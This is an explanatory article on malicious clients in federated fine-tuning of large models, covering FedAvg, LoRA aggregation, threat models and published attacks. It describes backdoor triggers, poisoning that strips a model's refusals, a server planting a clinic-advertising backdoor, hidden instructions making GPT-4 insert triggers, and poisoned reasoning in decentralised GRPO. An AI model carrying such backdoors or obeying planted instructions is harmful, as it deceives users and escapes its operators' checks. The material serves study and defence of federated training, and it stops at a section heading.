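# Malicious clients in the federated fine-tuning of large pre-trained models

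## How a shared model is fine-tuned by many clients

Federated fine-tuning adapts one large pre-trained model to data that many parties hold and do not want to hand over. A pre-trained model is a neural network that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of text, images or other data, and fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller, more specific collection. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes and sends the new model back to the clients. This keeps the data private, but it also prevents the server from checking what any client trained on. If a client trains on doctored examples, it returns an array of numbers much like those from other clients, and the server averages it in with the rest.

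### One round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the basic procedure with mobile phones in mind, and work on large language models still follows it. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random sample of clients and sends them the current global model. Each of these clients runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that batch, and repeats. After one or more passes over its data the client returns its model or, what comes to the same thing, its update, meaning the difference between the model it returns and the model it received. The server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more, and the next round begins from the result.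 This rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w′ = Σₖ pₖ wₖ = w + Σₖ pₖ Δₖ, with pₖ = nₖ / Σᵢ nᵢ

Here w is the global model at the start of the round, wₖ is the model that client k returns, Δₖ = wₖ − w is its update, nₖ is the number of its training examples, and w′ is the new global model. The sums run over the clients in the round. The two forms agree because the weights pₖ add up to one. With ten clients whose datasets are equally large, each client has a weight of one tenth, so a single update moves the global model by a tenth of the update's length. The formula does not limit that length, which is one reason researchers have proposed robust alternatives to the plain average.

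Averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally produce a network that works. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of two networks performed badly if they had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect, since every client in a round starts from the same w.

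### Why anyone trains this way

Hospitals are the standard example. Privacy law and internal rules make it hard for them to pool clinical notes, yet a model trained on one hospital's notes often does poorly elsewhere because patients, diseases and documentation habits differ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, cite a model for predicting hospital admissions whose accuracy fell by more than 20% on patients from outside. They fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter language models to identify drugs, tests and problems in clinical notes, and the relations among them. Each of several collections of notes represented one hospital.

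On the relation task with two sites, the federated model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.860 on one collection, against 0.648 for models trained on one site only. Part of that gap arises because Li and colleagues averaged the lower score over models from both sites, including the one that had never seen notes from the collection under test. A more informative comparison is with a model trained on all the notes in one place. On the task of finding entities, that model scored 0.856 and the federated model 0.850, so keeping the notes apart lowered the score by only 0.006 in this experiment.

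What clients federate is nearly always the fine-tuning. Training a large model from scratch takes resources that most participants lack, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, point out. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFedLLM*, therefore concentrate on the two stages that usually follow pre-training. In federated instruction tuning each client holds pairs of an instruction and a good response, and trains the model to predict the response word by word. For an instruction x and a response y the quantity to minimise is

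L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where yⱼ is the j-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. The instruction itself does not count towards the error. In the second stage, federated value alignment, each instruction comes with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and training pushes the model towards the first and away from the second. One of the examples that Ye and colleagues give is a request for bomb-making instructions, with a refusal as the preferred response. Nothing in either procedure depends on the responses being good ones. A client who swaps the refusal and the instructions runs exactly the same code.

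Honest clients have a reason to join. Ye and colleagues compared seven federated algorithms, including FedAvg, with clients training alone. They found that the federated models did better across the settings they tested, although no single algorithm was best in all of them.

### Training a small part of the model

The practical obstacle is the size of the model. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most about one megabyte per second. At that rate, uploading a model of eight billion parameters once would take more than four hours, since at two bytes per parameter it takes up 16 gigabytes. Hospitals have faster connections, but they would also have to send the whole model in every round and have enough memory to train it.

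Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids most of this cost. The client leaves the pre-trained weights as they are and trains a small set of added or selected parameters, and only these travel between client and server. The most common form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is simpler than the model itself, in the sense that a product of two thin matrices can represent it. Take a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA writes the adapted matrix as

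W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA,

where B has size d×r, A has size r×k, and the rank r is much smaller than d and k. For an input x the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. W₀ stays frozen, which means that training never changes it; training changes only B and A. At the start B is zero and A random, so BA is zero as well and the model behaves exactly as it did before. Hu and colleagues also multiply the product by a constant, α/r, which reduces the need to readjust other settings when r changes.

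A 4096×4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B and A have 4096×8 = 32,768 entries each, which leaves 65,536 numbers to train, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and at rank 4 the file that held the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. In the hospital experiments, LoRA cut communication by 98.5% compared with sending the full model.

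In a federated round, every client keeps its own copy of W₀. The server sends out the current B and A, the clients train them, and the server combines the results. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the server can combine them in several ways, which do not all give the same model. After training, one can add BA to W₀ permanently. The resulting model has the same shape as the original and runs just as fast.

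Prompt tuning goes further and leaves every layer of the network unchanged. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) puts a few extra vectors in front of these and trains only the extra ones. For T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors amounts to 20,480 numbers. With a model of this size, prompt tuning matched the quality of full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, but it did worse with smaller models. In the federated version, a client returns only the extra vectors.

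A learned prompt of this kind is a sequence of vectors, not readable text. Lester and colleagues looked for the real words nearest to their trained vectors and found little they could interpret, apart from the class labels they had used to initialise some of them. A server operator who read a prompt to check whether it was malicious would probably learn just as little.

### The threats and their names

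Security research on federated learning classifies attacks by what they damage. Privacy attacks try to recover a client's data from what that client sends. Availability attacks make the model useless for everybody, for instance by preventing training from converging. Integrity attacks, which are our focus here, make the model misbehave in a way the attacker has chosen. The model otherwise works normally, so good scores on ordinary tests don't rule out an integrity attack.

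Two forms of attack, backdoors and safety attacks, dominate the literature on large models. *Synergizing Foundation Models and Federated Learning* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a backdoor with a model that classifies film reviews correctly unless somebody adds the word "Wow!" to the end of a favourable one, which it then labels negative. The added word is the trigger, and without it the behaviour stays hidden. A safety attack needs no trigger. Malicious clients train their local models to comply with harmful requests, and if enough of this training survives the averaging, the shared model stops refusing such requests from anyone.

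Studies usually measure both by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. They define success differently, so an ASR of 80% can mean quite different things in two papers. A flipped label on a film review is easy to count, but a person or a program has to judge whether a long answer to a dangerous question amounts to compliance.

Honest clients have heterogeneous ("non-IID") data, meaning that no client's dataset is representative of the whole. Their updates therefore point in different directions, which helps attackers because an unusual update is weak evidence of malice. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) describes federated fine-tuning on medical datasets in different languages. In *FedLoVA*, Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) gave one client English product reviews, another German and a third Chinese. In other experiments,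 they used a common method of creating heterogeneity artificially, which is to give each client a random, uneven mixture of the labels.

Privacy protection can prevent the server from inspecting individual updates. These updates may reveal clients' data. McMahan and colleagues note that with certain simple text models, an update would show exactly which words a user had typed. In secure aggregation, clients use cryptography to mask their updates so that the server learns only the sum. FedAvg needs only a weighted sum, so it works well with secure aggregation, and Ye and colleagues kept to the steps of FedAvg partly to preserve this compatibility. Defences that examine clients one at a time are harder to combine with secure aggregation.

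### Software, deployments and simulations

Several open frameworks implement federated fine-tuning. The survey by Li and colleagues lists FederatedScope-LLM, NVIDIA FLARE, FATE-LLM, FedLLM (which runs on the FedML platform), OpenFedLLM and Shepherd, along with benchmarks such as FedPETuning, which compares four PEFT methods. FATE-LLM is designed for industry and includes tools to protect both the data and the ownership of the model, while Shepherd is a lightweight package for instruction tuning. According to NVIDIA, FLARE supports both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of language models.

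Documented use outside the laboratory is much rarer. The same survey notes that Google has used federated learning to train next-word predictors for phone keyboards, but that is a much smaller task than adapting a model with billions of parameters. The best-documented recent case is OpenFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. On 1 October 2025 the Berlin company Apheris announced, in *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda were joining AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson to fine-tune the model on their confidential structural data. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported the partnership independently that month.

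The five firms completed the joint training in under ten weeks, according to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Training ran inside five separate company environments, each with its own security and approval procedures, and Apheris had to find a one-month window that suited all of them. This is a vendor's description of its own product, though the membership is public. An anonymous saboteur would have found it hard to join because the members were five named companies that had agreed to work together, a safeguard that a federation of thousands of phones lacks.

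Most evidence on federated fine-tuning and attacks against it comes from simulation. A researcher divides a public dataset into shares, treats each share as one client's data, and trains all the clients on the same hardware. The hospital study also worked this way, with existing collections of notes as its sites, and its one test on fresh hospital data used 291 sentences from four patient records. Khazaei and colleagues ran their experiments in FederatedScope-LLM on a single type of consumer graphics card. They mostly used three clients, to match earlier work, and repeated some experiments with ten and fifty.

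The number of clients matters a great deal for security. If all clients hold equal shares of data, one malicious client supplies a third of every average when there are three clients, but only a fiftieth when there are fifty. With fifty clients, the same attack may well fail unless the attacker controls more of them or sends larger updates.

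## What a malicious client controls, knows and wants

Whether an attack works depends on the client's share of the average, what the attacker wants the model to do, how much of the client's software they can manipulate, what they know about the server, and how long they can keep participating. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these factors a threat model. Published attacks rely on very different threat models, and an attack that succeeds under assumptions that favor the attacker may fail in a real federation.

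### Goals

The crudest goal is to make the model worse at everything. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) call this untargeted poisoning, and in *Back to the Drawing Board* they studied it under the conditions of commercial federated systems. They point out that even small damage can serve the attacker. If an attack holds a handwriting classifier at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the operator has no benchmark that would reveal the loss, and a competitor may profit.

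Attackers who plant a backdoor or remove a model's refusals want to preserve its ordinary performance, because a visible drop in quality would give the operator a reason to investigate. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) explicitly include this goal in their attacker's objective.

Operators can check for missing refusals much more easily than for a backdoor. They only have to send the model harmful requests, whereas to check for a backdoor they need some idea of the trigger.

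### Control over the client

The weakest attacker can change only the training data, from which the client's unmodified software then computes the update. The safety attack of Ye and colleagues needs only this ability. The data is easy to get, because public datasets for safety training include answers labelled unsafe, and an off-the-shelf language model can produce more.

An attacker who can only poison data is limited in what updates they can send. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its derivative with respect to x is 1 when x is larger than y and 0 when x is smaller, so no choice of data yields a derivative of 50, whereas an attacker who writes the update directly can enter 50. Adding more poisoned data tends to increase the update's magnitude, and FedAvg also gives more weight to clients with larger datasets. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping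 each client's dataset size was a highly effective defence against data poisoning.

An attacker who controls the local training procedure can also change the learning rate, train for extra passes or add a term to the error that training minimises. Some data-poisoning attacks need this level of access too. A3FL, for example, is a backdoor attack that keeps adjusting its trigger by gradient descent against a modified copy of the global model. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (Vuillod, Moëllic and Dutertre, 2025) compared three published backdoor attacks on an image model and found that A3FL took more than 20 times as long to run as the simpler attacks.

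The strongest attacker chooses the submitted numbers directly and can offset a small weight in the average by sending an update with a larger norm. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) assumes attackers of this type in a LoRA federation. They follow the protocol and need not coordinate, but they can set the entries of the matrices B and A to any values.

Changing an update on a phone requires breaking into the device or the app, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues expect this attack to be rarer than data poisoning. The argument is weaker for language models fine-tuned by organisations. A hospital or company that trains on its own machines has access to the data, the code and the update, and a dishonest administrator there could change any of them. The assumption that an attacker controls only the data fits better where an outsider has slipped poisoned records into an honest client's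 dataset.

### Knowledge of the model and the defence

A client must receive the global model before training it, so an attacker who controls the client's software can inspect the model's parameters and test an attack on it before sending anything. An attacker who can only change a phone's data cannot do this, because the model the phone runs for its user is different from the one in training. The assumption that an attacker has access to other clients' data is much stronger, and Shejwalkar and colleagues reject it as impractical.

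Knowledge of the server's aggregation rule can make an attack much more effective. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, use an attack that starts from the average ū of the honest updates available to the attacker and sends

u = ū + γω,

where ω is a harmful direction and γ is the largest multiple that still gets past the server's rule. Suppose the server shortens every update longer than a threshold τ to exactly τ. An attacker who knows this can send an update of length τ, and the server will average it in unchanged. Such a person is an adaptive attacker. The attacker in the work of Ye and colleagues, by contrast, needs no knowledge of the defence, so a defence that stops this attack may still fail against somebody who has studied it. Several frameworks for federated fine-tuning are open source, and an attacker can read there which defences are on offer.

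### Open systems and closed groups

Vuillod and colleagues argue that backdoor researchers pay too little attention to whether the federated system runs for a long time and whether the attacker can take part throughout. A phone keyboard that keeps learning from its users runs indefinitely. An attacker can join late, wait, or return with new accounts. The attacker may also lose access to hijacked phones, or the server may stop selecting the attacker's clients, while honest clients continue to train the model. Researchers therefore usually confine malicious clients to an attack window and measure how long the backdoor survives afterwards.

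In a short run among a few known organisations, an attacker may have too few rounds to plant a backdoor, especially if the server stops training as soon as the model is good enough. But an attacker who stays until the last round may not need a backdoor that lasts through further training, because there may be none before the model is deployed.

The likely attackers differ too. In a closed group like the OpenFold3 partnership, the attacker would have to be a member, a dishonest employee or an intruder in a member's network. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the standard names for these two settings, cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device federations have thousands to billions of clients, and the server samples a small fraction of them in each round. Cross-silo federations have between two and a hundred clients, all of which take part in every round.

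### How often malicious clients take part

If m of N clients are malicious and the server picks n clients at random, the probability that the sample contains exactly j malicious ones is

P(j) = C(m, j) · C(N − m, n − j) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Vuillod and colleagues used 5 malicious clients among 100, with 10 sampled per round. The probability of a round without any of them is C(95, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.58, so at least one appears in about 42% of rounds. In an attack window of 30 rounds, the attacker can expect to take part in 12 or 13 of them and to supply 15 of the 300 updates. Honest clients always make up at least half of the sample, because there are only five malicious clients in total.

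If 3 of 10 clients are malicious and the server samples 3 at random each round, at least one malicious client appears in about 71% of rounds (1 − 35/120). Malicious clients form a majority in 22 of the 120 possible samples, or about 18% of rounds. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one malicious majority is 1 − (98/120)¹⁰, or about 87%. A defence that assumes an honest majority in every round would therefore probably encounter a round without one, even though 70% of the clients are honest.

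| Clients | Malicious | Sampled per round | Rounds with at least one malicious client | Rounds with a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 42% | none |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 71% | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 15 | 15% | none |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100% | none |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 5% | none |

If all clients have equal weight, malicious clients supply m/N of the average in the long run, no matter how many clients are sampled each round. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, tested two of the settings in the table, 1 malicious client among 100 and 1 among 10. The malicious client poisoned its own data but did not enlarge its update. The clients trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic, and the ASR was the share of articles with the trigger that the model put into the attacker's chosen category.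 After 50 rounds, the ASR was 7.5% with 100 clients and 98.9% with 10.

On film reviews the corresponding figures were 65.8% and 100%. These overstate the attack's effect, because models that had not been attacked already misclassified 22% and 42% of the reviews with the trigger. The news task gives a cleaner comparison, since the rate without an attack was about 1% in both settings.

### Which malicious shares are plausible

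Earlier papers on general degradation commonly assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of all clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones. Drawing on surveys and discussions with practitioners, they put the realistic maximum at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for direct manipulation of updates. Those shares of the keyboard's clients would still be a million and 100,000 phones.

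Their argument is largely about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or rent a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The botnet would have to evade malware scanners, and engineers would have to update the attack code whenever the app changed. People with these resources could use them to steal passwords or commit bank fraud instead. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also control the server.

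At these low shares, data poisoning did little damage under plain averaging. Accuracy on a handwriting task fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients were malicious. Direct manipulation by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%, which is hard to reconcile with Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust. With robust aggregation, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Some later work has adopted the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. *BadSampler* (2024), for instance, tests a new poisoning attack within them.

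The limits assume that the operator can keep fake accounts out. Mozaffari and colleagues distinguish compromised clients, real devices that the attacker controls, from fake clients, which the attacker creates. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in a hundred has the target app and real data. Under these assumptions, 100 compromised clients cost $10,000, while 112 fake ones cost $112. Either group would make up about a tenth of a federation with 1,000 genuine clients.

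Fake clients did less damage because they had no realistic data to build an update from. In an image-recognition experiment where the server took the median of the updates, 200 compromised clients reduced accuracy to 10.6%, roughly what random guessing among ten classes would achieve, while 251 fake clients reduced it to 32.8%. But when the attacker compromised one client, generated synthetic images from its data and gave them to 249 fake clients, accuracy fell to 13.3%. This attack would cost an estimated $250, compared with $20,000 for the one using 200 compromised clients. The prices are guesses, and the experiments involved neither language models nor backdoors. Still, an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals would have even less need to compromise real clients, because suitable training data is public.

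In a federation of five members, the smallest possible malicious share is 20%, so what matters is the chance that even one member is dishonest or hacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this risk minor because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective in cross-silo federations, but they tested only attacks that degrade the model's general performance. A single data-poisoning client among ten planted the news backdoor of Li and colleagues, which worked almost every time.

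Recent projects have opened large-scale training to strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a live run in which anyone could contribute updates to a 1.2-billion-parameter language model without registration or approval. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter run that used the same scoring system. A validator measures the model's error on small batches of data before and after applying a contribution, and selects each round's contributors partly on this basis. The system also normalises the updates so that nobody gains influence by sending one with a very large norm. *Agora* (2026) adds checks on each participant's hardware and a queue that admits newcomers gradually.

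These projects pre-train models from scratch, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, but they show that Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits may not hold in every federation. Hardware requirements make fake participants more expensive and a queue slows a sudden influx of them, but a patient attacker with enough money could get past both. The validator's test should catch contributions that make the model worse on ordinary text, but it would probably miss a well-made backdoor, which leaves performance on such text intact.

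### When the server or the starting model is the problem

Most research on malicious clients assumes an honest server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that tries to make a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic whenever a user's question contains a trigger phrase. The server fine-tunes the final model on poisoned examples after federated training ends, so no later honest updates can weaken the backdoor.

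The server lacks the clients' data, which makes the attack difficult. When Zhu and colleagues used invented question-and-answer pairs, the advertisement appeared in 93% of answers to questions with the trigger, but the quality of ordinary answers, as scored by another language model, fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. With the clients' real data, the backdoor worked in 95% of cases and quality hardly changed. They therefore had the server infer from the clients' updates which words had occurred in the training data, and asked a language model to write realistic examples around those words. With an eight-billion-parameter model and four clients, the backdoor then worked in 90% to 100% of cases, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at rank 1024. They had trouble training with ranks of 256 or less and concentrated on higher ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much smaller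 ranks that make LoRA efficient, where an update also reveals less about the data.

A model can also be backdoored before the first round, even when everyone in the federation is honest. Li and colleagues had a server ask GPT-4 for synthetic training examples. Hidden instructions made GPT-4 insert a trigger into a fifth of the examples and label these wrongly. The server trained a small text classifier on the examples and sent it to the clients as their starting point. After 50 rounds of honest training, the backdoor still succeeded in 94% to nearly 100% of cases on the two text tasks, though it was less effective on images. Defences that search for unusual updates would not detect this attack, because every client trained normally on clean data.

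### Poisoning shared answers

In decentralised reinforcement learning, participants can influence one another's models without exchanging updates at all. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method widely used to improve the reasoning of language models. Several participants generate answers, or completions, to a set of questions and share them as text. Each participant then scores all the completions, usually by checking the format and the final answer, and trains its own model on them. A completion's influence depends on its advantage,

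Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the same question. Training raises the probability of every token in a completion with a positive advantage. An attacker can therefore submit a correct answer with something malicious in the reasoning, and the other models learn both.

Suppose a fraction f of the completions for a question are poisoned and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward μ is then f and the standard deviation σ is √(f(1 − f)), so each poisoned completion has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). Their combined effect is proportional to f times this advantage, or √(f(1 − f)). This product peaks at 0.5 when half the completions are poisoned, and is still 0.4 when a fifth are. The effect weakens as honest models improve and receive more rewards.

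Blagoev and colleagues pursued four goals in separate experiments:

- making the models insert an arbitrary phrase into their reasoning;
- teaching them that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 equal 5;
- making them import a software library that an attacker could control;
- making their answers needlessly long, which raises the cost of running them.

One of four participants was malicious, and each trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The phrase appeared in nearly 100% of the honest models' completions within 40 iterations. The false arithmetic reached about 90% and the library just over 50%. The fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers. When all participants answered the same questions, the phrase attack failed if the malicious share was very low. The arithmetic attack, in which the attacker chose some questions and supplied every completion for them, lost little of its strength.

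Blagoev and colleagues then tried two defences. The first checks whether each token in a completion is among the 50 most likely according to the recipient's own model, which makes sense only if all participants have the same model. It stopped the phrase and the library, but not the false arithmetic or the long answers. The second has a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judge each completion, and sets the reward to zero if that model finds anything wrong. This also stopped the phrase and the library, but not the long answers. The false arithmetic spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. The paper's summary that the defences prevent everything except the long answers is too favourable to the first defence.

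In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned completions, but it also rejected about a quarter of the high-quality honest ones. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest completions, but also 37% of those with the inserted phrase. None of the attackers in these experiments tried to get around a defence. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might add text to a completion to make the judge approve it.

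## Averaging low-rank factors and what the server fails to check

For every layer that LoRA adapts, a client returns two matrices, B and A, which the server must combine with those of the other clients. The simplest method is factor-wise averaging, in which the server applies FedAvg to the B matrices and to the A matrices separately. FedIT, a framework for federated instruction tuning, uses this method, and so do most studies, according to Chen and colleagues, who propose an alternative called RoLoRA. But the model uses only the product BA, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products. A server that inspects only the factors may not detect the effect of their product.

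### Cross terms

Suppose client i has weight pᵢ. Exact aggregation changes the pre-trained matrix by Σᵢ pᵢBᵢAᵢ, the weighted average of the changes that the clients propose. Factor-wise averaging changes it by B̄Ā, where B̄ = Σᵢ pᵢBᵢ and Ā = Σᵢ pᵢAᵢ. With two clients of equal weight,

B̄Ā = ¼(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁),

whereas the exact average is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). The products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ are cross terms. They combine one client's B with the other's A, and neither client has trained that pair.

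The difference can be large even when B and A are single numbers instead of matrices. Suppose one client returns (B, A) = (1, 1) and the other returns (−1, −1). Each proposes a change of 1, since 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1, but both factors average 0, so the server changes nothing. Now suppose the clients return (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each proposes a change of 0, but both factors average 1, so the server changes the weight by 1. That change comes entirely from the cross term, the first client's B times the second client's A, which is 2 × 2 and which the averaging divides by four.

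For any number of clients, the gap between the two methods is

Σᵢ pᵢBᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā = Σᵢ pᵢ(Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā).

The error vanishes if all clients return the same B or the same A. Among honest clients it starts out small, because they begin the round with identical factors and the formula multiplies two small deviations. *SeFoRA* (2026), which introduces a way to combine adapters of different ranks, puts the error per round at the order of η² for one training step and η²E² for E steps, where η is the learning rate. *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that the error compounds over rounds, and *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) notes that it grows as the clients' data become more heterogeneous.

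These estimates apply to clients who train normally. An attacker who writes the factors directly does not use a learning rate, so η does not limit the cross terms the attacker can cause.

### Different factors, same product

The clients with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) proposed the same change in two different notations. LoRA always allows this. For any invertible r×r matrix Q,

BA = (BQ)(Q⁻¹A),

so infinitely many pairs of factors describe the same change to the model. Physicists call a freedom of this kind a gauge, and Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, borrow the word. They argue that the question of whether factor-wise averaging approximates the right average comes second. Before that, one has to ask whether raw factors are meaningful things to average at all, given that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of Q.

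Distances between factors are unreliable for the same reason. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart, yet both have the product 1. The pairs (10, 0.1) and (10, 0.2) are only 0.1 apart, but the second product is twice the first. A server that looked for outliers among the factors would flag the harmless difference and miss the one that doubles the product. The problem also affects detectors that examine only one factor, such as the classifier that *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains on changes in B.

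Honest clients in an ordinary federation start each round from the same B and A, which keeps their factors roughly aligned, though they can still drift apart during local training. *FedRot-LoRA* (2026) describes how misaligned factors partly cancel when the server averages them, and rotates each client's factors into a common orientation beforehand. A rotation preserves lengths, so it would map (−1, −1) to (1, 1) but could not map (10, 0.1) to (1, 1).

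Comparing whole weight matrices avoids the ambiguity. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, subtract the clients' adapted matrices from one another in pairs, which cancels the pre-trained weights and leaves the difference between two products. If the honest clients' A matrices span nearly the same row space, meaning that their adapters respond to nearly the same combinations of the input, then a client whose differences fall outside that space can be identified. In an experiment with a small Transformer that learned to copy text, the method correctly identified a contaminated client, a term that covers clients whose data are merely unusual as well as attackers. An attacker who stayed within the shared space would presumably escape detection.

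### What the remedies for accuracy mean for security

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid the cross terms. They wanted better accuracy with honest clients, so the security consequences described below are inferred from the algebra, not from experiments.

One remedy, used in FFA-LoRA, is to give all clients the same random A, freeze it, and train only B. The average of the products is then Σᵢ pᵢBᵢA = B̄A, with no cross terms. This makes the adapter less flexible, because A determines which r combinations of the input it can use, and a random A may leave out something the task needs. In RoLoRA, clients train B with A fixed in one round, then A with B fixed in the next, so each round's average is exact and both factors are trained.

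Chen and colleagues compared these methods on five language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, at rank 4. With three clients, mean accuracy was 88.2% for factor-wise averaging, 87.5% for FFA-LoRA and 88.3% for RoLoRA. With fifty clients, it was 70.7%, 76.5% and 85.8%. Cross terms are probably not the only reason for the decline, because the total amount of data stayed the same, leaving each of the fifty clients with much less, and FFA-LoRA, which has no cross terms, still lost 11 points.

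Freezing a factor should make updates easier to inspect, because the server already knows that factor and a client can no longer produce the same product from different factors. Alternation gives the same benefit within a round. Neither method prevents poisoning. A malicious B still enters the average with its full weight, and under alternation an attacker can shape A in one round and B in the next. *FedFit* (2026) also alternates, but it includes phases in which clients train both factors, and it corrects the resulting error afterwards. A server using such a schedule would especially need to check the combined factors in the joint phases. In *CFLoRA*, clients share a mask that selects complementary parts of the factors, which also makes the factor average exact.

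A second family of remedies computes the exact average. The server can place the clients' B matrices side by side and stack their A matrices on top of one another, so that

[p₁B₁ … pₙBₙ] · [A₁; …; Aₙ] = Σᵢ pᵢBᵢAᵢ.

The stacked pair can have a rank of up to nr. Ten clients with rank-8 adapters would produce an adapter of rank 80, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation* that the amount of data sent back grows with every client. FlexLoRA instead compresses the average to rank r with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the r strongest directions. FedEx-LoRA averages the factors and adds the missing difference to the frozen weights, which requires more computation and communication. Nguyen and colleagues look for two sets of client weights, one for the B matrices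 and one for the A matrices, that bring the product of the weighted sums as close as possible to the exact average. The clients then receive factors of the usual size.

Exact averaging doesn't guarantee better training. *Convergence Analysis of Aggregation-Broadcast in LoRA-enabled Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, factor-wise averaging makes the global model converge at the optimal rate. Under the same assumptions, exact averaging followed by truncation guarantees convergence only for the local models, because the clients never receive the part the server discards. These results describe training as the number of steps grows, so they are compatible with the poor accuracy that factor-wise averaging reached with fifty clients in a fixed number of rounds.

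With exact averaging, two clients who each propose no change can no longer produce a change when combined. An attacker's influence becomes proportional to its aggregation weight, as in ordinary FedAvg. But truncation would keep a malicious direction strong enough to rank among the top r, and this might push out an honest one. The near-exact method leaves a small gap from the exact average, and its weights depend on the factors that clients submit, including malicious ones.

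GLoRA, the gauge-aware method of Chen and colleagues, replaces each client's B with a standard basis for the space its columns span. The server averages the projections onto these spaces, takes the R directions with the most support among the clients, and averages the clients' changes within them. Rewriting the factors with another Q does not change the result. If R is at least the dimension of all the clients' spaces together, the result equals the exact average. With a smaller R, GLoRA would tend to drop a direction that only one client uses, which could remove the contribution of a lone attacker or that of an honest hospital with unusual patients.

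| Method | Cross terms between clients | Result changes if a client rewrites its factors | Works if the server sees only sums of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor-wise averaging | yes | yes | yes |
| A frozen throughout | no | no | yes |
| B and A trained in alternate rounds | none within a round | no | yes |
| Exact averaging | no | no | no |
| GLoRA | no | no | no |

The last column matters for secure aggregation, which reveals only sums to the server. The sums of the B and A matrices do not determine the sum of their products. To average the products exactly, the server must either see each client's pair of matrices or receive full d×k matrices, and the second option would cancel LoRA's reduction in communication. Freezing one factor avoids this problem.

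### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

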